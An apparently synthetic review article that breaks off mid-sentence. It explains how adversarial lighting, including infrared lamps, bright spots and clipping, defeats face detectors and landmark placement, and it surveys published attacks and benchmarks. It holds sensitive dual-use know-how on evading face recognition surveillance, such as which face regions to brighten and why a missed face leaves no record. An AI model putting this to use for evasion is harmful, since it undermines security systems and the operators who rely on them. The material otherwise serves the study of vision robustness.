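# Adversarial Lighting Attacks on Face Detection and Facial Landmarks

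## How a camera image becomes an aligned face

An adversarial lighting attack deliberately uses light to make a computer vision system give a wrong output. To attack face recognition, someone may shine a lamp into the camera, cast spots of light on a face, or make a room's lamps flicker. People nearby don't notice several of these attacks, because the light is infrared or flickers too fast for the eye to follow. Lighting attacks are a type of physical attack, which changes the scene in front of the camera rather than the image file. Other physical attacks use printed glasses, stickers or masks. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected 40 papers on physical attacks against face recognition, from 2016 to 2024, in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*.

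Recognition is the last of several steps. The software first finds the face in the image, locates points such as the eyes and mouth, and rotates and scales the face to a standard position. Light that disrupts one of these earlier steps can make the whole system fail, however good the recognition model is.

*Invisible Mask* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2018) describes how a system checks a user's identity. The camera takes a photograph. A face detector, software that finds any faces in an image and draws a box around each, picks out the largest face, and the system crops the image to that box. A second program finds facial landmarks, which are numbered points on the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, and the system uses them to centre the crop, a step called alignment. A neural network then converts the aligned crop into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the face. The system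 stores the embedding from the first visit as the user's profile, and on later visits it computes a new embedding and measures the distance between the two. With FaceNet, a recognition model that Google researchers published in 2015, Zhou and colleagues counted two faces as the same person if the squared distance was below 1.242. Systems that search surveillance video run the same steps on every frame and compare each embedding with many stored ones.

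### What the sensor records

A pixel in a camera sensor is a small patch of silicon in which an arriving photon can free an electron, and the camera measures the charge that builds up. Freeing an electron takes about 1.1 electronvolts. A photon's energy in electronvolts is roughly 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, so silicon can detect light up to about 1,100 nm, while the eye's response fades out at around 700 nm. Common infrared LEDs emit at 850 nm or 940 nm. Their photons carry about 1.46 and 1.32 electronvolts respectively, so the sensor can detect them even though they are invisible to the eye. Light from roughly 700 to 1,000 nm is called near-infrared (NIR).

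Silicon alone cannot separate colours, so manufacturers place red, green and blue filters over neighbouring pixels. The dyes in these filters separate visible light well, but they let through a good deal of near-infrared. Even blue pixels, whose intended range is furthest from the infrared, are still considerably sensitive at 850 nm, according to the response curves that Zhou and colleagues reproduce. An ordinary camera has no infrared channel, so its software treats the charge from infrared as red, green and blue light.

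Near-infrared often looks purple in a photograph because it brightens the blue and red channels more than the green. Zhou and colleagues photographed a person with and without an infrared spot on the face and subtracted one picture from the other. The spot had added brightness to the red, green and blue channels in the ratio 0.0852 : 0.0533 : 0.1521, which makes a light purple. This ratio comes from one pair of photographs and does not hold for every camera. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) projected infrared patterns on traffic signs and found the largest effect in the red channel. Dyes, sensors and colour correction differ between cameras, so a purple tint is common but can't be relied on to detect near-infrared.

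Most colour cameras have an infrared-cut filter, a layer in front of the sensor that passes visible light and blocks most near-infrared. It keeps colours accurate, since leaves and some black fabrics reflect near-infrared strongly and would otherwise take on a false tint. The filter still lets some near-infrared through. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues informally tested the cameras of the notebooks and phones around them, including the front camera of an iPhone 6s and the built-in camera of a MacBook Pro, and all of them registered infrared. They did not measure how much light got through, and whether it is enough for an attack depends on the filter and the lamp.

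Night-vision cameras have to admit near-infrared light because there is little visible light after dark. Recording near-infrared also lets them work with a lamp that lights the scene without dazzling people. Many security cameras keep an infrared-cut filter in place by day and move it aside at night. Zimmer and colleagues report that many modern vehicles have cameras without such filters, because a filter adds cost, weakens the image in low light and makes lane markings harder to detect. An active infrared camera lights the face with its own near-infrared source.

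### Exposure time and clipping

The number that a pixel records depends on how much light falls on it and for how long. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation*, write this as

value(i, j) = x(i, j) · k · ∫ l(i, j, t) dt,

where x(i, j) is the brightness that the subject itself contributes at row i and column j, l is the illumination at time t, and k is the camera's gain, the factor by which it amplifies the charge. The integral runs over the exposure time, the period for which the pixel collects light for one image. Most cameras in face recognition systems have a rolling shutter, meaning that the sensor exposes its rows one after another, so the integral starts slightly later for each row and a fast flicker can brighten some rows more than others.

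Pixel values can grow without limit in the formula, but in an ordinary 8-bit image they cannot exceed 255. The camera records any higher value as 255, a loss of detail called clipping. Suppose a cheek has the value 120 and the shadowed eye socket beside it has 60. If the light doubles and the camera responds in proportion, the values become 240 and 120, and the eye stands out more clearly. If the light triples, the cheek should reach 360 but is clipped to 255, while the socket rises to 180. At five times the original light, both are clipped to 255 and the edge between them disappears. No later program can restore the edge, because the image file holds the same number in both places.

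Automatic exposure is meant to prevent this. The camera measures the brightness of the scene and shortens the exposure time or lowers the gain when there is too much light. This works well when the light increases evenly. With five times the light and a fifth of the exposure time, cheek and socket return to 120 and 60. Uneven light is harder to correct. If a lamp raises the light fivefold on only one half of the face, and the camera settles on a third of the original exposure time, the lit half reads 200 and 100 and the unlit half reads 40 and 20. The contrast on the unlit half has fallen from 60 to 20. Zimmer and colleagues note that cameras in ideal conditions adjust to give similarly bright pictures, but that many photographs in real traffic-sign collections are still too bright or too dark.

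### Four face detectors

Four detectors appear repeatedly in research on lighting attacks. They differ in what they compute from the pixels and in whether they also produce the landmarks or a separate program does so afterwards.

The oldest is the Haar cascade, which Viola and Jones introduced in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (2001). It relies on Haar-like features, each of which is the sum of the pixels under the white part of a small template minus the sum under the black part (*An Analysis of the Viola-Jones Face Detection Algorithm*, 2014). A template with its black half across the eyes and its white half across the upper cheeks gives a large positive number on most faces, because eye sockets are darker than cheeks. To compute thousands of these sums quickly, the detector first builds an integral image, in which each entry holds the sum of all pixels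 above it and to its left. Any rectangle's sum then takes four look-ups. A learning algorithm called AdaBoost selects a small number of useful features from a very large set. The detector arranges these in a cascade, where a few quick tests reject most background windows and only the remaining windows go on to further tests. It outputs a box, without landmarks.

This design corrects for lighting by subtracting each image's mean brightness and dividing by its standard deviation before computing the features. If all pixels become brighter by the same amount or factor, the correction cancels the change exactly. It cannot cancel a shadow down one side of the face or restore detail lost to clipping.

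dlib, an open-source software library, has a detector that uses directions of brightness change instead of sums over rectangles. The technique is the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). Bakker, Boele and colleagues (2020), in *Real-time face and landmark localization for eyeblink detection*, take it apart step by step:

1. The program shrinks the image repeatedly by a factor of 5/6, so that one window size can match faces of all sizes.
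2. At every pixel it computes the direction in which brightness changes and rounds it to one of 18 directions.
3. It divides the image into cells of 8 × 8 pixels and builds a histogram for each cell. Strong edges add more to the histogram than weak ones.
4. It normalises each histogram by the total edge strength in the cell and its eight neighbours, which reduces the influence of local brightness.
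5. It describes each cell by 31 numbers: 18 for the signed directions, nine in which opposite directions count as one, and four for the edge strength of the surroundings.
6. It slides a window of 10 × 10 cells over the result, multiplies the 3,100 numbers inside by 3,100 learned weights, and adds up the products. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the window counts as a face.

The program repeats the last step with five sets of weights, one for each head rotation, and where several windows overlap on one face, it keeps the best one. *Max-Margin Object Detection* (King, 2015), by the library's author, showed that the training method matters as much as the features. King's method takes account of all the windows in each picture, whereas earlier methods trained on a sample of them. With this method, a single rigid HOG filter beat a leading model that treated the face as a set of movable parts.

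The HOG detector also returns only a box. In dlib, a second program then places 68 landmarks inside it. According to Bakker and colleagues, the program starts with the average landmark shape from its training data, centred in the box, and corrects this guess in 15 rounds. In each round, 500 small decision trees compare the brightness of pairs of pixels and shift the points slightly. The positions of these pairs move with the current guess. On 1,521 images from the BioID database, the eye centres computed from the landmarks were off by an average of 3.66% of the distance between the eyes. It matters for attacks that the program returns 68 points for any box, even one around a blank wall, because it always starts with a complete average face.

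MTCNN (multi-task cascaded convolutional networks) finds the face's bounding box and landmarks together. *Joint Face Detection and Alignment using Multi-task Cascaded Convolutional Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a chain of three neural networks of increasing size. The first scans the image at several scales and proposes candidate windows. The second rejects most of the false ones and adjusts the rest. The third refines the box and outputs five landmarks: the two eyes, the nose and the two corners of the mouth. Training jointly penalises errors in the face/non-face decision, the box coordinates and the landmark coordinates. In the last network, landmark errors have the same weight as face/non-face errors and twice the weight of box errors.

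RetinaFace needs a single pass. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *RetinaFace*, cover the image with preset boxes called anchors, 102,300 of them for an image of 640 × 640 pixels. For each anchor one network outputs a face score, a corrected box, five landmarks and a three-dimensional face surface. The training error for one anchor is

L = L(face) + 0.25 · y · L(box) + 0.1 · y · L(landmarks) + 0.01 · y · L(surface),

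where y is 1 if the anchor contains a face and 0 if it does not. The landmark output therefore has a meaning only where there is a face, and in use the software discards every anchor whose score falls below a cut-off. The landmarks go with it. Deng and colleagues also measured how far the two tasks help each other. Adding the landmark output to an otherwise identical network raised average precision on the hardest part of WIDER FACE, a large benchmark of everyday photographs, from 91.29% to 91.69%. The gain is real but small.

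| Detector | What it computes | Output of the detector | Where landmarks come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haar cascade | Differences between sums of pixels | Box | A separate program, after detection |
| dlib HOG | Histograms of edge directions | Box | A separate program, after detection (68 points) |
| MTCNN | Learned features, three networks in a row | Box and landmarks | The last of the three networks (5 points) |
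| RetinaFace | Learned features, one network | Score, box, landmarks and 3D surface | The same pass as the box (5 points) |

All detectors miss some faces even without an attack. Bakker and colleagues tested three detectors on AFLW, a collection of photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions. On 6,079 faces with limited head rotation, in images enlarged to twice their width and height, a Haar cascade found 83.0% of the faces, dlib's HOG detector 95.2%, and dlib's neural-network detector 98.0%. On the complete collection at original size, the figures fell to 41.1%, 62.3% and 87.6%. Bakker and colleagues attribute the drop to head rotation, but the second test also left out the enlargement, so small faces probably explain part of it. Whatever the cause, the two older designs perform much worse than the neural network in poor conditions.

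It is harder to establish which detectors are in common use in 2025 and 2026, because most commercial systems are closed. *A survey of facial recognition techniques* (Bahjat, 2025) still lists HOG and Viola-Jones among the methods for finding faces, but doesn't show how widely they are used. Widely distributed open-source software gives a better hint. InsightFace, the project behind RetinaFace, now supplies a successor called SCRFD, the OpenCV library includes a small detector called YuNet, and Google's MediaPipe uses BlazeFace. All three detectors predict the box and landmarks together. BlazeFace, which *Fast Facial Landmark Detection and Applications* (2021) describes among detectors for mobile phones, outputs six points: the eyes, a point near each ear, the mouth and the tip of the nose. The trend is towards joint prediction, but dlib and Haar cascades remain in older software and in much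 of the attack literature.

### Alignment

Alignment takes the landmarks and computes one rotation, one scale and one shift that bring them as close as possible to standard positions. For a point p in the photograph the new position is

p′ = s · R(θ) · p + t,

where s is the scale, R(θ) a rotation by the angle θ, and t the shift. The software then applies the same transformation to every pixel of the face.

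Suppose the software aligns a face using only the eyes, and the landmark program places them at (100, 120) and (160, 140), in pixels from the top left corner. The line between them slopes by 18.4 degrees, so the software rotates the face back by that amount. If a bright spot shifts the second landmark down by ten pixels, to (160, 150), the slope becomes 26.6 degrees and the software rotates the face about eight degrees too far. It also shrinks the face by about 6% too much, because the eyes seem further apart than they are. With five or 68 landmarks, the other points reduce the effect of a single error, but if the light displaces many points in the same direction, few correct ones remain to offset the error. The embedding network then receives a tilted face, which was rare in its training data.

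Deng and colleagues measured how much face detection and alignment affect recognition. They replaced MTCNN with RetinaFace for both steps in ArcFace, a leading recognition model, and left its network and training objective unchanged. On CFP-FP, a harder test that pairs frontal with profile photographs, accuracy rose from 98.37% to 99.49%, which removes about two thirds of the errors. On LFW, a standard set of mostly frontal photographs, accuracy rose only from 99.83% to 99.86%. They used RetinaFace on the training images as well as the test images, so the gain from better localisation includes the benefit of training on better crops.

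### When one stage returns nothing

A detection failure occurs when a face is present and the detector reports none. Some researchers, including Fang and colleagues, call an attack that causes this a denial-of-service attack. The following example, with invented scores and distances, shows how such a failure affects the pipeline. An employee stands twice in front of a door camera that accepts a face if the detector's score exceeds 0.5.

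| Stage | Ordinary light | Light that defeats the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | One box, score 0.97 | Best score 0.31, so no box |
| Landmarks | Five points | Does not run |
| Alignment | Upright crop | Does not run |
| Embedding | One list of numbers | Does not run |
| Comparison | Distance 0.70, below 1.242: match | Does not run |

The program runs the later stages once for each box the detector returns. If there is no box, the recognition model receives no input, so a more accurate one would not help. A missed face leaves the same record as an empty corridor, whereas a detected stranger produces an embedding that matches nobody, which the system can log and an operator can review.

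Landmarks still depend on face detection when a model predicts the box and landmarks jointly. When Zhang and colleagues tested MTCNN's landmarks, the detector found no face in 13 of the test images. To get landmarks for these images, they had to crop the central region of each one themselves and feed it to MTCNN's last network.

Published accounts do not always say which stage failed. Zhou and colleagues write that their infrared attack on face search makes the landmark program return the empty set. Their software, AlignDlib, runs dlib's face detector and then places the landmarks, and the landmark step returns points for any box it receives. An empty result therefore most likely means that the detector found no face.

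### What an attacker may aim for

Besides detection failure, the literature distinguishes two aims. Dodging is meant to stop the system recognising the attacker, and impersonation is meant to make it recognise the attacker as a chosen victim. Let f(a) be the attacker's embedding in ordinary light, f(a′) the attacker's embedding under attack, f(v) the victim's embedding, and τ the threshold. Dodging succeeds if the distance between f(a′) and f(a) is greater than τ, and impersonation succeeds if the distance between f(a′) and f(v) is at most τ. Impersonation is harder because the embedding has to land near one particular point, whereas almost any large displacement is enough for dodging. Impersonation also requires the system to detect the attacker's face, align it and compute an embedding.

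Papers use the term "dodging" differently. Zhou and colleagues count detection failure as one way of dodging. Fang and colleagues use the term when the system matches the attacker with another person in its database, with both people photographed under the same flickering lamp. This usage is closer to impersonation, although the attacker does not choose the victim.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked images on which the attack achieved its stated aim. Wang and colleagues divide the number of successes by the number of all adversarial images. For detection failure, Fang and colleagues divide by the number of images in which the detector found a face before the attack. These definitions can give different rates for the same experiment. Suppose a detector finds a face in 90 of 100 photographs in ordinary light, and in only 30 of those 90 under attack. By the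 second definition, the success rate is 60 out of 90, or 67%. Dividing by all 100 images and counting every one without a detection as a success gives 70%, but this includes ten images in which the detector had found no face before the attack.

An attack's success rate per image is also hard to apply to video without knowing how many frames the system examines. A five-second clip at 30 frames a second has 150 frames. If the attack defeats the detector in 95% of them, the detector still finds the face in seven or eight, and a search system may need only one of those.

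## How lighting makes face detection and landmark placement fail

Difficult light can cause three failures before recognition starts. The detector may miss a face, it may draw a box that is shifted or the wrong size, or the box may be good but the landmarks inside it misplaced. A missed face ends the process. After either of the other failures, the system still computes an embedding from the badly cropped or tilted face and compares it with the stored ones, and nothing in its output shows that the crop was bad.

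To decide whether a box is right, researchers compare it with one that a person drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. If two boxes have the same size and one lies a distance s to the side of the other, then

IoU = (w − s) / (w + s),

where w is their width. A box 100 pixels wide that is 18 pixels off has an IoU of 0.69, and at 33 pixels off it still has 0.50. Many tests accept any box with an IoU of at least 0.5, so they can count a face as found when a third of it lies outside the crop.

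### Haar features and reversed contrast

Yamada, Gohshi and Echizen (2013), in *Privacy Visor*, examined which parts of a face should be dark for a Haar cascade to detect it, so that they could design infrared goggles that prevent detection. They took a cascade from the OpenCV library, trained on 5,000 pictures of faces and 3,000 other pictures, and overlaid the features of its 1st and 10th stages. The areas that should be bright clustered around the nose, and those that should be dark clustered around the eyes and nose. To make detection fail, an attacker therefore has to brighten the eye region and the sides of the nose, or darken the areas that should be bright. Yamada and colleagues concentrated on the dark areas because a lamp can only brighten.

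Suppose the cheeks have an average brightness of 120 and the eye region 60. A feature that subtracts the eye value from the cheek value then equals 60. If a light falls mainly on the eyes and raises them to 150, the feature drops to −30 and now counts against a face. The cascade's lighting correction cannot repair this, because subtracting the mean brightness does not change the difference between the two areas, and dividing by the standard deviation changes its size but not its sign.

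Clipping can remove the difference between two neighbouring areas altogether, because any pixel value above 255 is recorded as 255. Suppose the areas have values of 100 and 160. If a lamp adds 80 to both, they still differ by 60. If it adds 120, the brighter area clips and the difference shrinks to 35. If it adds 160, both areas clip to 255 and the edge between them disappears.

Lighting can make a detector miss a face even when the cascade still accepts a window on it. A cascade usually accepts a face at several window sizes, and the software treats this agreement as confirmation. In the tests by Yamada and colleagues, a candidate window counted as a face only if at least two other candidates of different sizes lay inside it, so a light that left just one isolated candidate would still cause a miss.

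### Edge histograms and local spots

dlib's HOG detector uses edges, and its normalisation protects it against even changes in brightness. This follows from the steps that Bakker and colleagues described. If every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount, the differences between neighbouring pixels stay the same, and so do the histograms. If every pixel becomes 1.5 times as bright, all edges become 1.5 times as strong, but so does the total edge strength by which the program divides them. Both arguments hold only as long as no pixel clips. In an area where every pixel is 255 there are no edges, and dividing by the surroundings cannot bring them back.

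A bright spot on part of the face also does damage, because its rim creates a strong false edge that suppresses the weaker real edges next to it. Suppose a cell and its eight neighbours each have an edge strength of 20, which gives the middle cell 0.11 of the total of 180. If the rim adds 360 to one neighbour, the total rises to 540 and the middle cell's share drops to 0.04, although the light has not changed anything in that cell. dlib's actual formula is more elaborate, but the effect goes in the same direction. The rim also adds edges in directions that do not belong on a face.

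Reversed contrast harms the HOG detector less than it harms a Haar cascade. When dark and light swap sides across an edge, the gradient direction turns by 180 degrees. This changes which of the 18 signed orientation bins the edge falls into, but the nine unsigned bins stay the same because they treat opposite directions as one. The HOG detector also adds up all the evidence in a window before deciding, whereas the cascade discards a window at the first stage it fails. Clear edges on the mouth and jaw can therefore make up for a washed-out eye, if the window's score was well above the threshold to begin with.

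### Learned detectors and their training images

A neural network learns what a face looks like from example pictures, not from hand-written rules about dark eyes or edge directions, so how well it handles unusual light depends on the lighting in those pictures. Many detectors were trained on the same pictures. According to *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* (2022), the detectors MTCNN, RetinaFace and DSFD all used WIDER FACE, whose photographs show 62 kinds of event. Its labels describe the lighting on each face as "normal" or "extreme", so the detectors' training included some badly lit faces.

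*UG2+ Track 2* (2019) took four face detectors trained on WIDER FACE and tested them on photographs from DARK FACE, a collection of 10,000 pictures taken in the dark. None performed acceptably without adaptation. The paper suggests that earlier collections, despite their variety of poses and face sizes, contain too few heavily underexposed faces for detectors to learn what they look like.

*AegisBench* (2026) isolates the effect of training more cleanly, although its detectors look for people in aerial photographs and not for faces. It darkened search-and-rescue pictures to three levels of severity. At the darkest level, three detectors with different designs found nobody. After further training on pictures from the two milder levels only, they found 19%, 12% and 6% of the people at the darkest level. The darkest images had therefore still contained usable information, which the networks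 had not learned to use. Further training is of limited help with clipping, because a network can only learn from whatever detail has survived elsewhere on the face.

*AegisBench* also shows that, before the extra training, a lower score threshold would not have recovered the people missed at the darkest level. Average precision, which takes account of boxes with low scores as well, was below 0.2% at that level. This measure runs from 0 to 100% and rises as a detector finds more of its targets and makes fewer false reports. After the training, it was 36.8% for the best detector, well above the 19% of people that this detector reported at its normal threshold, so a lower threshold might now help that detector.

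### Shifted boxes

Finding a face in the dark is easier than drawing an accurate box around it. *Learning to Enhance Low-Light Image via Zero-Reference Deep Curve Estimation* (2021) brightened 6,000 DARK FACE pictures with Zero-DCE and then ran the face detector DSFD on them. Average precision was 30.3% when a correct box needed an IoU of 0.5, 1.5% at 0.7, and practically zero at 0.9. *Rethinking Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026) used a newer detector, YOLOv8, and the results for all the brightening methods also fell substantially at 0.7.

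Darkness is probably not the only cause of the fall at the IoU threshold of 0.7. On a face ten pixels wide, a sideways error of two pixels already reduces the IoU to 0.67, so small faces easily fail this test. Labelers also draw boxes differently, and only some include the forehead and ears. *Are Face Detection Models Biased?* questions whether IoU is a valid measure for this reason, and reports that the detections from DSFD and RetinaFace looked good on visual inspection.

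Changes much too weak to hide a face can also shift its box. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) studied LowKey, MIM and TIP-IM, three attacks that add faint noise to an image file so that the ArcFace recognition model no longer matches it with the person shown. The attacks change each pixel by at most 8 or 12 brightness levels. The researchers applied them to 3,000 photographs of 300 celebrities, and calculated the noise for the box that MTCNN had drawn on the original picture. When they ran MTCNN again on the altered pictures, the new boxes had an average IoU of 0.93 to 0.94 with the old ones, equivalent to a purely sideways shift of 3 to 4% of the box's width.

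This small shift weakened two of the attacks. Croft and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the original and altered pictures, which ranges from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). A lower similarity means a stronger attack.

| Average similarity | LowKey | MIM | TIP-IM |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the old box | −0.58 | −0.16 | −0.01 |
| With the new box | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

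Croft and colleagues conclude that the noise was fitted too closely to one crop. TIP-IM hardly changed, possibly because it randomly rotates and distorts the picture while calculating its noise, so the noise doesn't depend on one exact position. All six averages are below 0.15, the threshold for a match in the paper's illustration. LowKey and MIM became weaker, but most of their pictures would probably still have escaped recognition.

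A larger change in the crop had a larger effect. When the recognition system used a different detector from the one the attacker had prepared for, LowKey's success rate fell from 100% to as little as 22%, but it stayed at 99% between MTCNN and RetinaFace, whose boxes are similar. In the comparison that Croft and colleagues examined statistically, however, overlap between the detectors' boxes accounted for only about 15% of the variation in how much the attacks weakened. They recovered much of the loss by calculating the noise for several detectors at once, which raised LowKey's success against OpenCV's detector from 66% to 90%.

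The noise was digital and the photographs were already aligned, so the experiment tested neither light nor misplaced landmarks. Still, the same difficulty should affect anyone who calculates a light pattern for a specific crop, because the pattern changes the image the detector uses to place its box. Light on a face also usually changes pixels by far more than 12 levels.

### Landmarks in a correct box

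dlib's landmark program returns 68 points for any box, so it cannot report that it has failed. The form of its calculation shows why:

S(k+1) = S(k) + r(k),

where S(k) is the list of points after round k, and r(k) is the correction that the decision trees compute from the image and the current points. Each round adds a shift to the coordinates, and none can delete a point or return "no face".

The empty result in *Invisible Mask* therefore suggests that the face detector failed, and the paper's formula supports this. Zhou and colleagues write the output of their landmark step as either the empty set or n sets of points, one set per face. A step that decides how many faces there are must include a face detector. Fang and colleagues also conflate detection with landmark placement when they say dlib uses HOG to obtain the 68 points, since HOG only supplies the box around the face.

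The trees compare the brightness of pairs of pixels inside the box. If clipping sets both pixels of a pair to 255, their difference is zero, and the tree takes the same branch for every face. The correction then no longer depends on where this person's eye is. The points stay close to where an average eye would be, though corrections from parts of the face that are still visible may move them. The result can look quite good on an upright face in the middle of the box, but it will be further off on a tilted or turned face.

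Newer landmark models are neural networks, but most of them have a fixed number of outputs too. Ren, Jin and colleagues (2026) divide them into two groups in *FreqFLD*. Coordinate regression predicts the position of each point directly. Heatmap regression produces a map for each point that shows how likely it is to be at each place in the image, and the software usually picks the place with the highest value. Even a nearly flat map has a highest value, so the model still returns a position for an eye that isn't visible. A flat map indicates that the position is uncertain, but the system must be designed to check for this.

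### Measuring landmark error

The standard measure is the normalised mean error (NME):

NME = (1/N) · Σ ‖p(i) − q(i)‖ / d.

Here N is the number of landmarks, p(i) is the correct position of landmark i, q(i) is the predicted position, and ‖p(i) − q(i)‖ is the distance between them in pixels. Dividing by d, a distance on the same face, makes errors on large and small faces comparable. *FAHCD-Net* (2026) lists the distance between the outer corners of the eyes and the distance between the pupils as common choices for d. The choice affects the reported error. If the pupils are 60 pixels apart and the outer corners are 90 pixels apart, a 3-pixel error is 5% of the pupil distance but 3.3% of the corner distance.

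Averaging over all points can hide large errors in one part of the face. Suppose a model places 98 landmarks on a face with d = 100 pixels. A light spot moves the eight points around one eye by 30 pixels, and the other 90 points are 3 pixels off. The NME is (8 × 0.30 + 90 × 0.03) / 98, or 5.2%, which is close to the average of good models on a difficult benchmark, even though the model no longer locates the eye correctly.

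Researchers therefore also report a failure rate, but they define it in two ways. *FGTBT* (2026) defines it as the share of images whose NME exceeds a threshold, while the formula in *FAHCD-Net* uses the share of individual landmarks whose error exceeds it. With a threshold of 10%, the face in the example passes under the per-image definition, even though eight of its 98 landmarks fail under the per-landmark definition.

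A local error matters most when the software aligns the face by the eyes alone. If the eye landmarks are 60 pixels apart and the light shifts one of them down by 6 pixels, the software turns the crop by arctan(6/60), or 5.7 degrees. If the software instead uses the best overall fit to five landmarks in typical positions, the same error turns the crop by about 1.4 degrees. If the light also shifts the mouth-corner landmark on that side down by 6 pixels, the angle grows to about 2.4 degrees.

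### Detection in the dark

The DARK FACE dataset provides the most extensive measurements of face detection in poor light. *HLA-Face* (Wang, Yang and Liu, 2021) compared several detectors on its 4,000 test pictures, most of which show streets at night. DSFD scored 16.1%, down from over 90% on WIDER FACE.

| Detector and treatment | Average precision on DARK FACE |
|---|---|
| RetinaFace, unchanged | 8.6% |
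| DSFD, unchanged | 16.1% |
| DSFD after the best of the brightening programs tested | 41.4% |
| DSFD adapted by Wang, Yang and Liu without labels for dark faces | 44.4% |
| DSFD trained further on labelled dark faces | 46.0% |
| Winner of a 2019 competition, training with labels allowed | 62.5% |

The drop is only partly due to light. Wang and colleagues point out that the two collections also differ in content. DARK FACE is full of street lamps, headlights and illuminated signs, while WIDER FACE includes many posters and paintings. But brightening the pictures, which doesn't change their content, recovered 25 percentage points. Most of the loss that the later methods could repair therefore came from poor image quality.

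Dark pictures are noisy and have false colours as well as being dim, and a program that improves them for human viewers can make detection worse. Three of the programs that Wang and colleagues tried lowered DSFD's score. One distorted details, one blurred edges while removing noise, and one turned dark areas green. *Self-DACE++* (2026) similarly reports that strong noise removal smoothed away fine detail that RetinaFace needed. *Rethinking Low-Light Image Enhancement* adds that some programs whiten parts of the picture, which can interfere with locating the face.

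Brightening programs rank differently in different tests. RetinexNet, the program that produced the green areas, lowered DSFD's result to 12.0% in Wang and colleagues' test. In the Zero-DCE paper, DSFD did slightly better with RetinexNet than with Zero-DCE at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. The two groups used different parts of DARK FACE, and perhaps different settings, so neither result is a good guide to how RetinexNet would do with another camera.

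More recent detectors do better when they can train on dark faces. *FRBNet* (2025) adds a network that processes the dark picture before passing it to a detector called TOOD. After training on DARK FACE, it reached 65.1% average precision and found 82.7% of the faces, missing about one in six. The paper uses its own division of the collection into training and test pictures, so these results are not directly comparable with the table. FRBNet was also built and trained for dark pictures, so the figures of 8.6% and 16.1% better indicate how a detector without that preparation performs on a dark street, although both figures come from detectors that date from 2019.

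### Landmarks in difficult light

Lighting appears to do much less harm in landmark benchmarks. The WFLW test set has 2,500 photographs with 98 landmarks each, and labels show which photographs have difficult lighting, blur, covered faces or extreme head positions. The table shows the NME in per cent, where d is the distance between the outer eye corners. FreqFLD is the model by Ren and colleagues, and SDM and LAB are older methods for comparison.

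| Model | All test images | Difficult lighting | Blur | Covered faces | Extreme head position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDM (2013) | 10.29 | 9.32 | 11.28 | 13.03 | 24.10 |
| LAB (2018) | 5.27 | 5.23 | 6.32 | 6.79 | 10.24 |
| FreqFLD (2026) | 4.50 | 4.55 | 5.15 | 5.53 | 7.54 |
| FAHCD-Net (2026) | 4.02 | 4.25 | 4.70 | 5.18 | 7.09 |

Difficult lighting hardly raises the newer models' error, and the two older models have slightly lower error under it than on the whole collection. Head position affects the error far more, although the measure somewhat exaggerates this effect. When a head turns sideways, the eye corners appear closer together, so d shrinks and the same error in pixels gives a larger measured error.

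These numbers may understate how much lighting harms landmark placement. The column for all test images includes turned and covered faces, which push the average up, so it doesn't show how the models do on well-lit frontal faces. The models also receive pictures already cropped to the face, so they place landmarks even on faces that a detector would have missed. Finally, a person had to mark 98 points on every photograph, so the collection is unlikely to include faces too overexposed for anyone to find the eyes. If it does, their "correct" positions are partly guesses.

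Landmark models seem to depend less than detectors on having been trained on similar pictures. Ren and colleagues' model had an error of 4.85% on WFLW when trained only on three other collections, compared with 4.50% when WFLW was included in training. However, those three collections also consist of everyday photographs, so this result is only weak evidence of how landmark models perform at night or under adversarial lighting.

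Measurements for overexposed and side-lit faces are scarcer. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (2022), which is mainly about differences between groups of people, also compared dim with bright scenes and found a statistically significant difference for the commercial detectors from Microsoft and Google and for three academic ones. However, even a small difference can be statistically significant in a large collection, and the "bright" scenes were ordinary well-lit ones, not overexposed ones.

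*State of the Art of Quality Assessment of Facial Images* (2022) explains that shadows can hide the eyes, nose and mouth, and very bright areas can hide their contours. It also cites a test of two face recognition neural networks on the Extended Yale photographs, which show the same people as the lamp is moved progressively to the side. Accuracy fell significantly when the lighting was moderately bad and drastically when it was poor. The test measured only final recognition accuracy, so the drop could come from the crop, the landmarks or the embedding.

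## Infrared light aimed at the camera

The simplest way to disturb a camera with invisible light is to wear small infrared lamps that point at its lens. The lamps appear in the picture as bright spots on and around the face, while people in the room see only a pair of glasses. Zhou and colleagues say that lamps pointed at the camera interfere with its sensor, whereas their own lamps light the face and fool the alignment software.

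The Privacy Visor, from Japan's National Institute of Informatics, is a pair of goggles with infrared LEDs. *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes Agile, a device that instead uses an infrared laser in a pair of glasses.

### How a small lamp disturbs a large part of the image

Skin scatters light in all directions, so only a tiny fraction of the light on a face enters the lens. A lamp pointed at the camera shines directly into the lens, so even a weak one can look far brighter than the face. The lens focuses this light onto a small patch of the sensor, where the pixels clip at 255.

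The light also degrades the image outside that patch. Dust, fingerprints and the lens surfaces scatter some of it, which lays a haze over the face and lowers its contrast. Some light also bounces between the pieces of glass in the lens and forms ghosts, which are faint copies of the lamp elsewhere in the picture. In CCD sensors, which were common in older digital cameras, a pixel that collects too much charge can overflow into its neighbours. This happens much less in the CMOS sensors used in current phones and security cameras.

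Auburn University's *Assistant professor exposes vulnerability in AI-powered security cameras* reports that a laser pointed at a home security camera reflects inside the lens and creates distortions that stop the camera's software from recognising motion or people. The owner gets no warning that the view is blocked.

At close range, distance changes neither the brightness of each pixel in the lamp's spot nor the share of the face that the spot covers. At twice the distance, a quarter as much of the lamp's light enters the lens, but the images of the lamp and the face also shrink to a quarter of their area. Further away, the lamp's image becomes smaller than a pixel or than the blur of the lens. The spot then stays the same size and dims with distance while the face continues to shrink, so the spot covers more of the face until it is too dim to matter.

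Ambient light has a stronger effect, because the camera adjusts to it. A pixel on the face has the value
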